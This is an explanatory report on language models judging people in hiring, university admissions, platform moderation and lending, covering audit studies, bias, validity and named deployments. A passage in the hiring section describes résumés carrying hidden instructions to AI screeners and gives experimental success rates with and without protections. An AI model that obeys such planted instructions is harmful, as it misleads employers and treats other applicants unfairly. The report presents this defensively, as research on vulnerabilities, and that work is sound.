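# How language models judge people's character and competence in hiring, admissions, moderation and customer screening

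## What it means for a language model to judge a person

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. Organisations now use these models to assess people. An employer submits a job application and asks whether the applicant deserves an interview. Universities submit applications for places, online platforms submit users' posts, and companies submit what they know about customers. The answer may be one word, a number or a page of prose, but it usually goes beyond the contents of the file to how capable, trustworthy or risky the person is. Most of the vocabulary for these judgments comes from psychologists and economists, who studied how people make them long before machines were used.

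### One application, from file to decision

Suppose Teresa Lund applies to be a reporting analyst at an insurance company. Her résumé lists five years at a freight company, where she "wrote SQL queries for the weekly delivery reports" (SQL is the standard language for getting data out of a database). It also lists a new reporting system that she led, which the company cancelled after a year, and then fourteen months without a job while she looked after her father. In a reference, her former manager calls her punctual and a pleasure to work with.

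The insurer's software collects the documents, converts them to plain text and adds a prompt, the written instruction to the model. The prompt describes the job, lists the requirements (SQL, three years of reporting work, clear writing) and asks for a recommendation, a score from 0 to 100 and reasons. The model returns "shortlist" and 74. The reasons describe a strong, reliable candidate with solid SQL skills, but include some doubt about her commitment because of the gap. The software stores this output. A recruiter may then read the reasons and open the file, or a program may invite everyone above 70 and send the others rejections that no person has reviewed.

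*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a general design for résumé screening that follows much the same order: intake of the documents, controls on who may change the rules, evaluation by the model, a record, then review and action. The design treats the applicant's text only as evidence, so a hidden sentence in Lund's résumé ordering the model to shortlist her should have no effect. The paper also distinguishes the decision interface, which is the form of answer the organisation requests, from the model's actual power. A model that gives only a yes or no has less power if a recruiter can overrule it than a model whose detailed checklist a program acts on without human review.

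### From the document to the person

"Is the cover letter clearly written?" is a question about a document. "Did she handle the cancelled project well?" is about something Lund did, and "Is she reliable?" is about Lund herself. People answer the last two kinds of question differently. *Moral contamination*, an article on how an actor's history affects judgments of the act, cites an example in which people think it worse to punch someone in the face than to utter a racial slur in private, yet think the person who utters the slur is the worse person. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* starts from a theory that people making moral judgments care more about character than about whether a given act was right. A content moderator can likewise ask whether a post breaks a rule or whether its author is a bad actor.

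In hiring, judgments tend to move from the document to the person in small steps. A cautious reader would conclude from one line of Lund's résumé that she knows SQL, but not how well. To say she is good at it, the reader has to guess at the quality of queries nobody has seen. Calling her competent generalizes from one skill to many. Calling her a strong, reliable candidate also predicts her future conduct, and the only evidence for that in the file is a few kind words from one manager.

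The organisation decides how much judgement to ask of the model. Among the interfaces that Roy and colleagues tested, one has the model report only whether evidence for each qualification is present, absent or unclear, and another has it give a single suitability score from 0 to 100. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a trial pipeline on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers, and asked it for a prose summary, ratings from 1 to 5 of experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall hiring recommendation on the same scale. A reader can judge experience more or less directly from a résumé but has to infer professionalism and fit.

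Psychologists call the result of such inference an impression. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) distinguishes it from a stereotype, which is a generalisation about people based on the group they belong to. The doubt about Lund's commitment in the model's output could be either, and the wording would be the same. It would be an impression, though a shaky one, if it came from her own fourteen months away, and a stereotype if it came from an association between women, caring and weak careers.

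### Combining the evidence

A holistic judgment is one overall verdict that the judge reaches without a fixed rule for combining the evidence. The model's 74 for Lund is holistic. In a mechanical judgment, somebody scores the items separately and then computes the verdict by a rule fixed in advance. The insurer might rate Lund from 1 to 5 on each requirement, giving her 4 for SQL, 5 for experience and 3 for writing, and use the rule

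suitability = (w₁ × SQL) + (w₂ × experience) + (w₃ × writing),

where the w's are weights. With every weight at 1 she gets 12. If the insurer doubles the weight on SQL she gets 16, and so would anyone else with her ratings. The gap in her career costs her nothing under either version, because nobody put it in the rule.

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, whose worked examples follow this pattern, clear up two common confusions. Mechanical judgment can use subjective material, such as an interviewer's rating, since the distinction concerns only how the pieces come together. And a verdict with good reasons attached is still holistic if the judge combined the evidence "in the mind". That second point matters a great deal for language models, which supply fluent reasons on request. (Research on selection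 has mostly found that rules predict as well as holistic judges or better.)

Asking for separate ratings does not make a judgment mechanical either. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* distinguishes how an applicant is rated, globally or aspect by aspect, from how the ratings are combined, by algorithm or by intuition. The Texas pipeline rated aspects, but the model produced the overall recommendation itself, with no formula connecting it to the other scores.

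A language model is a fixed set of numbers that turns input into output, but its judgments do not seem mechanical in the sense that matters for selection. Nobody at the insurer chose how much the gap should count relative to the SQL, nobody can look the weight up, and it may differ from one file to the next. A scoring rule is also perfectly repeatable, as *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* points out in contrasting such rules with holistic review in medical school admissions. But a language model's output can vary even at "temperature 0", the setting meant to remove randomness, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

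### What can go wrong, and how to name it

The halo effect is the tendency of one good or bad trait to affect the ratings of unrelated traits. A model shows it if the manager's remark that Lund is a pleasure to work with raises the model's estimate of her SQL skills. Models may not show this effect as strongly as people do. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave five models and a group of human participants descriptions of people who varied in competence, benevolence and integrity. The participants' ratings of the three traits rose and fell together, merging into a general "good person" impression, while the models' ratings of the traits were less closely linked.

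Attribution means assigning a person's success or failure to internal causes, such as ability and effort, or to external ones, such as difficulty and luck. Lund's project may have been cancelled because she led it badly, which would count against her, or because the freight company ran out of money, which would not. Whoever judges her can't tell which from the résumé, so they have to assume a cause or leave the question open.

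Judgments are consistent when the same evidence gets the same verdict across runs, wordings, orders and models. Lund's file should score about 74 again if it is scored tomorrow or if the reference is placed before the résumé.

A verdict is valid if it tracks the quality it is meant to measure. If the scores are valid, applicants who score 74 should turn out to be better analysts than applicants who score 60. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) lists three forms of evidence for validity that US guidelines accept. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with later job performance. Content validity means that the test resembles the work, as it would if the insurer gave Lund a real query to write. Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying characteristic that good performance requires.

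Bias is a systematic difference in verdicts or errors between groups that the quality being judged does not explain. If Lund's file scores 80 under a man's name, the screener is biased. It is also biased if, whatever the name on the file, it consistently underrates people who have taken time out of work to care for relatives, since most of them in this applicant pool are women.

A model can be consistent without being accurate or unbiased, so a buyer who checks one of these properties has not checked the others. In a test by Roy and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a suitable résumé for a backend software job on every run. After the researchers removed the evidence for three required qualifications, it still shortlisted the résumé on every run, which was consistent but wrong. Its average score on a 0–100 scale fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but its yes or no decision never changed. Consistency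 does not protect against bias either, and a consistent bias affects people whom an erratic one would miss. The models that Lerman and Dover tested were more consistent than the human participants and also showed stronger and more systematic effects of age, gender and religion.

A judge can also be valid on average but unfair to a group. Imagine that the insurer screens 1,000 people, of whom 900 have unbroken careers and 100 have taken time out to care for someone. The model judges 810 of the 900 correctly, but only 55 of the 100. Most of its mistakes in the smaller group are rejections of capable people. Its overall accuracy is 86.5 per cent, but its accuracy for the group that includes Lund is 55 per cent, which is close to chance. Raghavan and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association uses the term "predictive bias" for a related fault, in which an assessment systematically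 over- or under-predicts for a particular group.

### How this differs from a conventional scoring model

Software scored job applicants well before language models existed. Raghavan and colleagues examined 18 vendors of such assessments in April 2019 and found that eight built them from data on the client's past and current employees. For the insurer, a vendor would choose an outcome to predict, perhaps sales, performance reviews or how long people stay. Existing employees would take the assessment, and the vendor would fit a statistical model to find which answers went with success on that outcome.

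Every step depends on past data. The insurer has no record of how the people it turned away would have performed, so the model learns only from those it accepted, and Raghavan and colleagues note that this skews the model towards similar applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes the same limit in a résumé model. Hiring potential could be measured only for applicants who had reached an interview, so the training data left out everyone else. Some vendors avoid the gap by predicting the recruiter's decision instead, which in effect assumes that people the recruiter passed over had little potential. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) adds that a model trained on past hiring decisions inherits any human bias in them. Even a measure that looks neutral can do harm. For example, a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work will mark down people with more to do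 at home.

A language model needs none of this preparation. Gaebler and colleagues stress that it can produce hiring recommendations from a high-level description of the task, without any earlier ratings of candidates. It also accepts free text, so the insurer can enter Lund's cover letter and reference as they are. The insurer can change the standard for the next applicant by replacing "three years" with "five years" in the instructions, or by adding that the company values resilience. A conventional model usually needs new data and new training to apply a new criterion.

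When a language model is prompted to judge people, nothing in the set-up forces anyone to check whether its verdicts are any good. Someone who builds a conventional model can check its predictions against recorded outcomes, however flawed, but someone who writes a prompt has only the output, which can read well even when the verdict is wrong. Gaebler and colleagues found that the candidates the model favoured generally had more experience and more polished interview answers, but they judged it difficult to determine how far the ratings reflected real qualifications. The experiments by Roy and colleagues do not establish that the scores predict success at work either. Past human judgements can also still influence the model, because it learned from text that people wrote. Its developers then adjusted its behaviour in ways that, Gaebler and colleagues caution, may leave traces of bias that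 are hard to foresee.

### The correspondence audit

Researchers without data on outcomes can still test whether a judge treats similar cases alike. Social scientists have done this since the 1960s with audit studies. *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) defines these as field experiments in which the researcher randomises one or more characteristics of real or hypothetical people, sends them out to be judged and measures the effect on the judgments. Early audits mostly used trained testers who turned up in person. A correspondence audit sends only written applications, which are matched except for a cue such as the name.

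Most audits of language models trace their origins to *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They adapted the résumés of real job seekers, removing names and contact details and swapping schools and employers between the two cities so that nobody would recognise the originals. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find the names most distinctive of White or of African-American babies. They then asked members of the public in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that people did not read as expected. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one résumé in each pair was randomly given an African-American-sounding name.

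Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, they must have caused the gap. In-person audits can't establish the cause as firmly, since two testers always differ in something besides race, and they know what the study is for. The method predates Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, which cites British correspondence tests from 1970 onwards, though later papers sometimes credit them with inventing it.

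Researchers adapt the design to language models by putting the model in the employer's place. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) paired invented candidates who matched in education, work history, age and gender and differed only in name, and gave each to the model with a real job posting. The prompt gives the model the role of hiring manager and asks whether the candidate should get a phone screen, to be answered yes or no in "exactly one lowercase word". Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs.

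This test became the standard tool because it needs no outcome data and no agreed measure of merit. It also uses only documents, which are all the model would see in real use, and a researcher can submit the same one thousands of times without taking up an employer's time. Vohra and Ravikiran crossed 12 base profiles with 40 name pairs to get 480 applications in each of three fields, and sent five models 40,726 requests in all.

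But the move to language models makes the test less realistic. A callback in Boston was a real employer's decision about an applicant it believed was real. A "yes" in these experiments usually has no consequences, and it comes from a short prompt that may look little like the one an employer uses. Vohra and Ravikiran call names a thin signal of race and gender, and say their results don't certify any deployed system as fair or unfair. An audit that finds no bias can also mislead. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a screener that deletes names and pronouns before the model receives the file. It would pass a name-swapping audit, yet when they removed such details from the Texas applications, a statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

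## How models screen job and college applicants

Employers and universities already use AI to screen real applicants, but outsiders know much more about some of these systems than others. The best evidence is a description by the organisation or a named official speaking for it. Press reports about unnamed employers are weaker evidence, and vendors' product pages are weaker still, because they show that a feature is for sale, not that anyone uses it. Many accounts also refer to "AI" without specifying the kind, and several university systems seem to be conventional scoring models rather than language models.

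### Hiring

Many employers manage applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that follows each candidate from application to offer or rejection. Workday, a large vendor and the defendant in a major US discrimination case, describes software that collects applications, builds a profile of each candidate and moves candidates through the screening stages. According to Roy and colleagues, language models now extend these systems by extracting skills and employment histories from résumés so that software can match people to jobs, a use the vendor Greenhouse describes. They also compare a candidate's evidence with a list of recruiter-approved qualifications. Vendors also sell "recruiter agents" that carry out several steps in a row, such as finding candidates, checking their qualifications and drafting messages to them.

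Extraction can decide the outcome of an application even when no model judges the applicant's competence. Suppose Teresa Lund, the reporting analyst with five years at a freight company, applies through such a system. If the tool records the one year that her cancelled project ran as the length of the whole job, her profile will show one year of experience instead of five. A recruiter who filters for at least three years will not see her name.

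The recruiter usually makes the final decision formally, but Roy and colleagues point out that the software influences which applications get attention and how candidates are first described to the recruiter. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 30 files, the other 370 have in practice been ruled out by their ranking.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that some job applicants were putting instructions to AI screeners in their résumés. When Roy and colleagues tried this on four models, the planted instructions succeeded about 96 per cent of the time in the least protected set-up. Marking off the applicant's text from the hiring rules cut that to below 6 per cent. Recruiters can create a similar problem by asking the model to waive a requirement that only an HR administrator may waive. Such requests succeeded about 65 per cent of the time without clear permission rules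 and 1 per cent of the time with them. The researchers wrote the résumés and the attacks themselves, so these figures show how vulnerable a poorly protected set-up is, not how often people exploit it.

Automated interviews come at a later stage, when software questions the candidate, records the answers and may write an assessment for the employer. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, writes that a growing number of firms use AI for first-round interviews because it saves time and money. The article describes a study which found that candidates act differently when AI interviews them, and that the AI can't detect when they exaggerate. An assessment written from a transcript can therefore repeat an inflated claim in more authoritative language. Such assessments may contain a summary, ratings and a recommendation, as in the Texas experiment by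 Gaebler and colleagues, though that was a researchers' trial.

It is hard to estimate how many employers screen applicants with a language model. As evidence that language models have moved into routine use, Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88 per cent of respondents said they regularly used AI for one or more business functions, up from 78 per cent the year before. But the question covered AI of any kind in any function, so the 88 per cent includes companies that use AI only to reconcile invoices. In the same survey, 62 per cent said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents, again for any purpose. Neither figure measures applicant screening. A useful survey would ask employers whether a language model scores or ranks their applicants, and whether anyone reads the applications it ranks low.

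### Virginia Tech's essay readers

Universities have described their systems in more detail, sometimes under pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as borrowing from hiring managers. Virginia Tech's published procedure states that its system uses a large language model.

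Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two members of the admissions team used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and if their scores differed by more than four points, a third person read the essay and resolved the discrepancy. For the cycle that opened in August 2025, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two readers with a model. A second person now reads the essay if the model's score and the first reader's differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* state that the model's role is to "confirm, not replace, the human reader's score" and that people make all final admissions decisions.

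A second person reads an essay only if the model's score differs from the human reader's by more than two points. If the human reader gives an essay a 9, a model score of 8 or 7 does not trigger another reading, but a 6 does. Under the old rules, two human readers could have given it 9 and 6 without triggering another reading. The university does not explain how it combines the scores after a disagreement, but if the model's score is only used to confirm the human reader's, the 9 presumably stands when the model gives 8 or 7.

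The procedure can't catch an error that both readers make. Suppose an applicant writes in short, plain sentences about bringing up her younger brothers, and the essay deserves a 10 under the scoring guide. The human reader mistakes the plain style for a lack of thought and gives it a 6. The model has picked up the same preference for ornate prose and also gives it a 6. Because the scores match, nobody reads the essay again, and the applicant loses four points. Any score from 4 to 8 from the model would have had the same result. A second human reader could have made the same mistake, but human readers differ in their tastes, while a single model applies the same preference to every essay in the pool.

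The lower threshold may also be less strict than it looks. A program that gave every essay a 7 would go unnoticed whenever the human score fell between 5 and 9. Virginia Tech's model is surely better than that, but agreement between the two scores is weak evidence that either is right, particularly if most essays get middling scores. Virginia Tech reports that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but neither the announcement nor the FAQs give the results.

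Virginia Tech uses a model to help read application essays because it receives so many. It had a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2 per cent more than the year before, for about 7,000 places. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, an Associated Press report, adds that even with 200 essay readers the university was notifying applicants later and later. Juan Espinoza, its vice provost for enrolment management, told Gecker that the model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour and would save at least 8,000 hours of work. At about two minutes per essay, people would need roughly 7,700 hours to read four essays from every applicant once, so his estimate is close to the time needed for the entire second reading. Disagreements would reduce the saving. If they sent one essay in ten to a second person, the extra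 readings would take about 770 hours.

According to Gecker, the model learned to score essays from past applicants' essays and the rubric that readers use. The university did not state in its announcement what the rubric rewards, so a 9 could be a judgment of the writing or of the applicant. Judging the applicant is a real possibility because Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads the research team, has also worked on *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*.

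### Writing at Chapel Hill, authenticity at Caltech

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used software to score applicants' writing since 2019, and has kept that score fairly separate from its judgment of the applicant. The practice became a public controversy only in January 2025, when the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, reported it. *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) identified the software as Project Essay Grade, from Measurement Incorporated. The program is a conventional scoring model rather than a language model. It measures characteristics of an essay and predicts a score from how those characteristics matched the scores human graders gave to other essays.

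UNC supplied those scores from its strongest evaluators. In a February 2018 pilot, the company rescored essays that the admissions office had already graded. After a second pilot in 2019, the university adopted a model that grades essays from one to four. UNC sends the essays without identifying information and receives the scores. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) reports that the university chose this vendor because the product would assess mechanics, complexity and grammar and leave the content to people. Evaluators can override the score, and the university does not use it to make an initial cut of applicants. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, did not think a decision would ever depend on that score alone.

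The writing score is one of several in an applicant's file. UNC's reader guidelines for 2022–23 list performance, programme, extracurriculars and personal quality as the main categories, and the university maintains that an evaluator reads every essay. An applicant with clumsy grammar could still do well on personal quality if the evaluator doesn't let a low writing score influence the other ratings. Halo effects make that influence a real risk, although a human reader would notice the clumsy grammar even without the software.

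Caltech's system is for applicants who submit research projects. A student uploads the research to a chatbot, which interviews the student about it on video, and Caltech faculty review the interview. The admissions director, Ashley Pallie, told Gecker that the tool gauges authenticity. She said the university wants to know whether the student can "claim this research intellectually" and whether there is "a level of joy" around the project. Probing questions seem a sensible way to find out whether a student understands work submitted under her name. They seem less suited to judging joy, because a nervous student may have done every experiment herself and still look miserable on camera. Faculty who judge her passion from a few minutes of video are judging her personality. In this account the chatbot only conducts the interview and the faculty judge it, so the model has much less influence on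 the assessment than the tool's novelty suggests.

### Medical schools and the "no" pile

Some medical schools use software to sort applications before anyone reads them. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *AI will now read your medical school application* describes an AI system at the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, which gets about 5,000 applications a year. The system sorts every application into yes, no or further review. Members of the admissions committee then read the "yes" and "further review" files and choose about 800 people to interview. Rona Woldenberg, the associate dean for admissions, said the sorting leaves the committee with between 1,500 and 2,000 applications to review.

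If those numbers are right, the software marks at least 3,000 applicants a year as a "no", and they never reach the committee. The article also calls "further review" the largest group, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. In the article, admissions leaders say that the tools make recommendations, which staff review to confirm that applicants have met the criteria. Perhaps someone at Zucker briefly checks the "no" pile, but a capable applicant whom the software has misjudged needs someone to read the file, not just check it against minimum grades and test scores. Rejecting people without a full reading is older than the AI, since several schools have long used simpler programs to set aside applicants with low academic scores.

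Zucker and the NYU Grossman School of Medicine both use AI to screen the structured parts of applications, such as academic credentials and extracurricular experience. Zucker's system does not receive the applicant's name, place of birth or photograph. NYU's researchers trained their tool on more than 14,000 applications from 2013 to 2017 and the human screeners' decisions on them, then compared its recommendations with human decisions in a later cycle. The tool's output did not affect admissions during that trial. Both schools reported that their software repeatedly matched human reviewers' recommendations, and they began using it for that reason.

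By that standard, a tool does well if it repeats the screeners' mistakes. It learns whom the school used to invite, which is only indirectly related to who becomes a good doctor, and the AAMC acknowledges that past bias may carry over. The schools do gain consistency. Graham Keir, a neuroradiologist who advises Zucker on AI, said that the same inputs will always give the same outputs. That may well be true of conventional scoring models, which these systems appear to be. If a school replaced one with a language model, the same inputs might give different outputs.

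Two other schools planned to go further. The University of Cincinnati's medical school intended to start with essays, and its staff hoped to detect traits that applicants don't claim for themselves, such as conscientiousness in someone who writes about public service. Of the admissions systems described so far, this one comes closest to using software to judge an applicant's character. George Washington University was developing a tool to cover the whole application.

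### Summaries and transcripts

In many other uses, the AI does not judge the applicant. Georgia Tech introduced a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts, so staff don't have to type each course into a database. Stony Brook University has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out circumstances such as an illness or a parent's death. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the essay and the full application, an official told ABC11 for *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*.

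A summary can still affect the judgment. If Stony Brook's tool mentions one student's illness and misses another's, the counsellor will read two similar dips in grades differently. North Carolina State's procedure reduces this risk somewhat, because the same person then reads everything.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé matching | Résumé and job requirements | Skills, work history, match or ranking | Recruiter, or an automatic filter | Offered by vendors |
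| First-round AI interviews | Candidate's answers | Interview record, sometimes an assessment | Employer | Reported, employers unnamed |
| Virginia Tech | Four short essays | A score for each on a 12-point scale | Admissions staff | Confirmed; language model |
| UNC | Essay without identifying details | Writing score from one to four | Evaluator, who can override it | Confirmed after press reports; conventional model |
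| Caltech | Research project and student's answers | Video interview | Faculty | Confirmed by an official; chatbot |
| Zucker | Academic record and activities | Yes, no or further review | Committee, for all but the "no" group | Confirmed by an official; apparently a conventional model |
| NYU Grossman | Academic record and activities | Screening recommendation | Admissions staff | Confirmed by an official; apparently a conventional model |
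| Stony Brook | Essays and recommendation letters | Summary | Admissions officers | Confirmed by an official as a test; type of AI unspecified |
| North Carolina State | Application and transcript data | Summary | The person who reads the full file | Confirmed by an official; type of AI unspecified |

### The congressional inquiry

Nobody seems to know how many colleges do any of this. Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told Gecker that the extent of the trend was hard to gauge because it was so new. Her association added a section on AI to its ethics guide in 2025, urging colleges to use the technology with transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity.

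On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. He asked how, and how widely, colleges use AI in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships, and how they check that the outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially. He also asked about applicants' own use of AI, and how well colleges' efforts to identify and address it have worked. The two uses may reinforce each other, since Walberg suggested that AI help with essays could increase the number of applications, and colleges cite rising numbers as their reason for using AI. The Common Application, a platform through which students apply to many colleges at once, reported 9.4 million first-year applications for the 2025–26 season, 5 per cent more than a year earlier.

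*House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Walberg's hope that GAO's work will help determine "whether Congress should act". The most serious claim in his letter is that some schools are reportedly using AI to make final admissions decisions or considering it. He names no such school and cites no source. Zucker's sorting comes close to making final decisions, at least for rejections, if nobody reads the files in its "no" pile.

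## How models judge platform users and customers

Platforms and financial firms assess their users and customers, but someone posting on a forum or paying a bill through a banking app usually doesn't expect to be assessed, as a university applicant does. On a platform, a human or machine moderator may rule that a single post breaks a rule, or may decide that the account holder is a repeat offender, a fraudster, a child or someone acting in bad faith. A wrong judgment of the account holder can lead to the loss of the whole account, rather than just one post.

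### From one post to the account

Suppose a moderation model labels every post on a discussion site as allowed or not, and the site suspends any account that collects three violations in 90 days. The model judges only the posts. A fixed rule turns its labels into a verdict on the user, so this is a mechanical judgment, and the model's mistakes add up. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless posts, independently of one another, a well-behaved user who writes 30 posts in that time has about a 0.3 per cent chance of suspension, while one who writes 300 has a 58 per cent chance. Real mistakes probably cluster, which is worse for some users, because a model that misreads a piece of slang is likely to misread it whenever the same user writes it.

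The site could instead ask a language model for a holistic judgment of whether the user is malicious, based on the account's history, including recent posts, earlier labels and private messages. With that context, the model may correctly identify a user who keeps setting off the drugs filter as a nurse writing about doses. It may also treat three earlier violations as evidence of bad character when all three labels were wrong. The user will find this judgment harder to contest than a label on a single post, because it doesn't rest on any particular sentence she could defend.

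In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts on its consumer plans belong to people under 18, and it planned to extend this to the EU within weeks (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The signals OpenAI lists include how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. The system seems more like a conventional scoring model than a language model reading conversations, although "usage patterns" is a broad term.

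If the system estimates that a user may be a minor, it moves the account to a version for teenagers. According to the technology site TestingCatalog, that version has tighter limits on material such as graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm, and is the default when the user's age is uncertain. OpenAI notifies the user by email and in ChatGPT, and adults can restore the full version by verifying their age. Verification may require a selfie, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

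Moving a user's account to the teenage version is a fairly mild action, since the user learns of it and can prove the system wrong. Even so, OpenAI will hear mostly from adults mistaken for teenagers, because a teenager mistaken for an adult gets no notice and has little reason to want one.

### What language models do in finance, insurance and housing

A language model can take part in a decision about a customer in several ways. Suppose Teresa Lund, the reporting analyst, applies for a mortgage. The model might copy her income from her payslips into a table that a conventional model uses to calculate her risk. It might summarise her file for an underwriter and mention the fourteen months without pay. Or it might make the decision itself and return "deny".

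Most figures on AI in finance do not separate these roles. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 75 per cent of traditional institutions and 69 per cent of fintechs (newer technology-based firms) had adopted generative AI, which includes language models. The most common uses of AI were internal, such as process automation (79 per cent) and software engineering (75 per cent), according to the Cambridge Judge Business School, which published the survey. Fraud detection was at 58 per cent, but that figure covers AI of any kind.

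"AI" can also include old statistical methods. According to the European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Special topic* on AI, when the EBA asked EU banks about AI in spring 2024, the methods they reported included regression analysis, which predates computers. A later EBA list (2025) treats summarising documents, profiling customers and assessing creditworthiness as separate uses, but it too covers AI in general.

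The evidence suggests that conventional models still do most credit scoring. Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) write in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models are not standard as standalone credit models and typically predict less accurately than established methods when working from tables of figures. Language models are better suited to extracting information from text for a conventional model to use.

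Language models may also explain scores they did not produce. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a growing line of research in which a conventional model scores the borrower, a second program calculates how much each item in the file contributed, and a language model turns those numbers into prose. The paper warns that the prose may be fluent but ungrounded, and more persuasive than the correct explanation. Lund could read that she was rejected because of her career gap when the size of the loan actually determined her score.

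A few systems let a language model predict default directly. *LendNova* (2026) describes one that, after six versions, came within 3.63 per cent of an industry baseline on AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. The paper withholds some figures because of the system's "commercial deployment", which is the clearest sign here that somebody uses a language model to score borrowers. Its builders developed it for that task, and an off-the-shelf model can do far worse. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict whether it would repay. With that first, simple prompt, GPT reached an AUC of 50.5 per cent on real loans from the lending platform LendingClub.

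Lenders' use of AI may be changing. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, a report on the 2024 experiments described below, noted that lenders were not then relying on AI for key decisions on new mortgages. In 2026 the Bank of England reported that its AI Consortium, a forum for public bodies and private firms, was studying the effects of AI's spread into uses such as credit risk assessment. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38 per cent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63 per cent relied on outside products for document classification, underwriting and risk scoring, but this figure does not separate reading Lund's payslips from judging her.

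Public evidence on the other fields is thinner. Banks use AI to search transactions for patterns that suggest fraud or money laundering. These searches start with a payment, though they may lead to a judgment of the customer. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the British industry body techUK, describes AI agents that detect fraud in live contact centres. techUK presents this as a real deployment but doesn't say whether the agents score callers or alert staff. Its insurance example is about pricing supply-chain risk rather than judging people.

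The evidence on tenant screening comes from an experiment in which Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate invented applications for a one-bedroom apartment. The ratings show how models judge tenants when asked, but not how many landlords ask them to.

| Judgment | What AI does | Role of language models | Evidence |
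|---|---|---|---|
| Is a ChatGPT user under 18? | Predicts age from account signals | Unspecified | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Will a borrower repay? | Scores applicants and processes documents | Extraction, explanation and some direct scoring | Surveys and research papers; one system reported in commercial use |
| Is a customer committing fraud or laundering money? | Looks for suspicious patterns | Agents in contact centres, exact role unclear | EBA and an industry body |
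| Is a policyholder a good risk? | Prices supply-chain risk, in the example from techUK | No documented scoring of individuals | Industry body |
| Will a tenant pay the rent? | Rates invented applicants | Direct scoring | Experiment only |

### The 2024 mortgage experiments

Bowen, Stein and colleagues first reported the best-known test of language models as lenders in May 2024, and revised the paper in 2025 under the title *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They chose mortgages partly because strict anti-discrimination rules apply there, and the text of those rules was probably in the models' training data. They did not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for underwriting.

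They took 1,000 real applications from 2022, which US lenders must disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned three to each application (640, 715 and 790) and labelled the applicant Black or white. That gave six versions of each application and 6,000 in all. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and which interest rate to offer, and fitted the answers to an equation:

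answer = (a × credit score) + (b × Black) + a constant for each loan.

The constant absorbs everything the six versions share, such as income and property value, so b measures the effect of the label.

Labeling an applicant as Black lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points and raised the average interest rate by 0.35 points. A credit score 61 points higher raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the label reduced approvals about as much as a credit score 120 points lower. The gap was wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, a Black borrower with an average-sized loan would have paid about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an identical white borrower.

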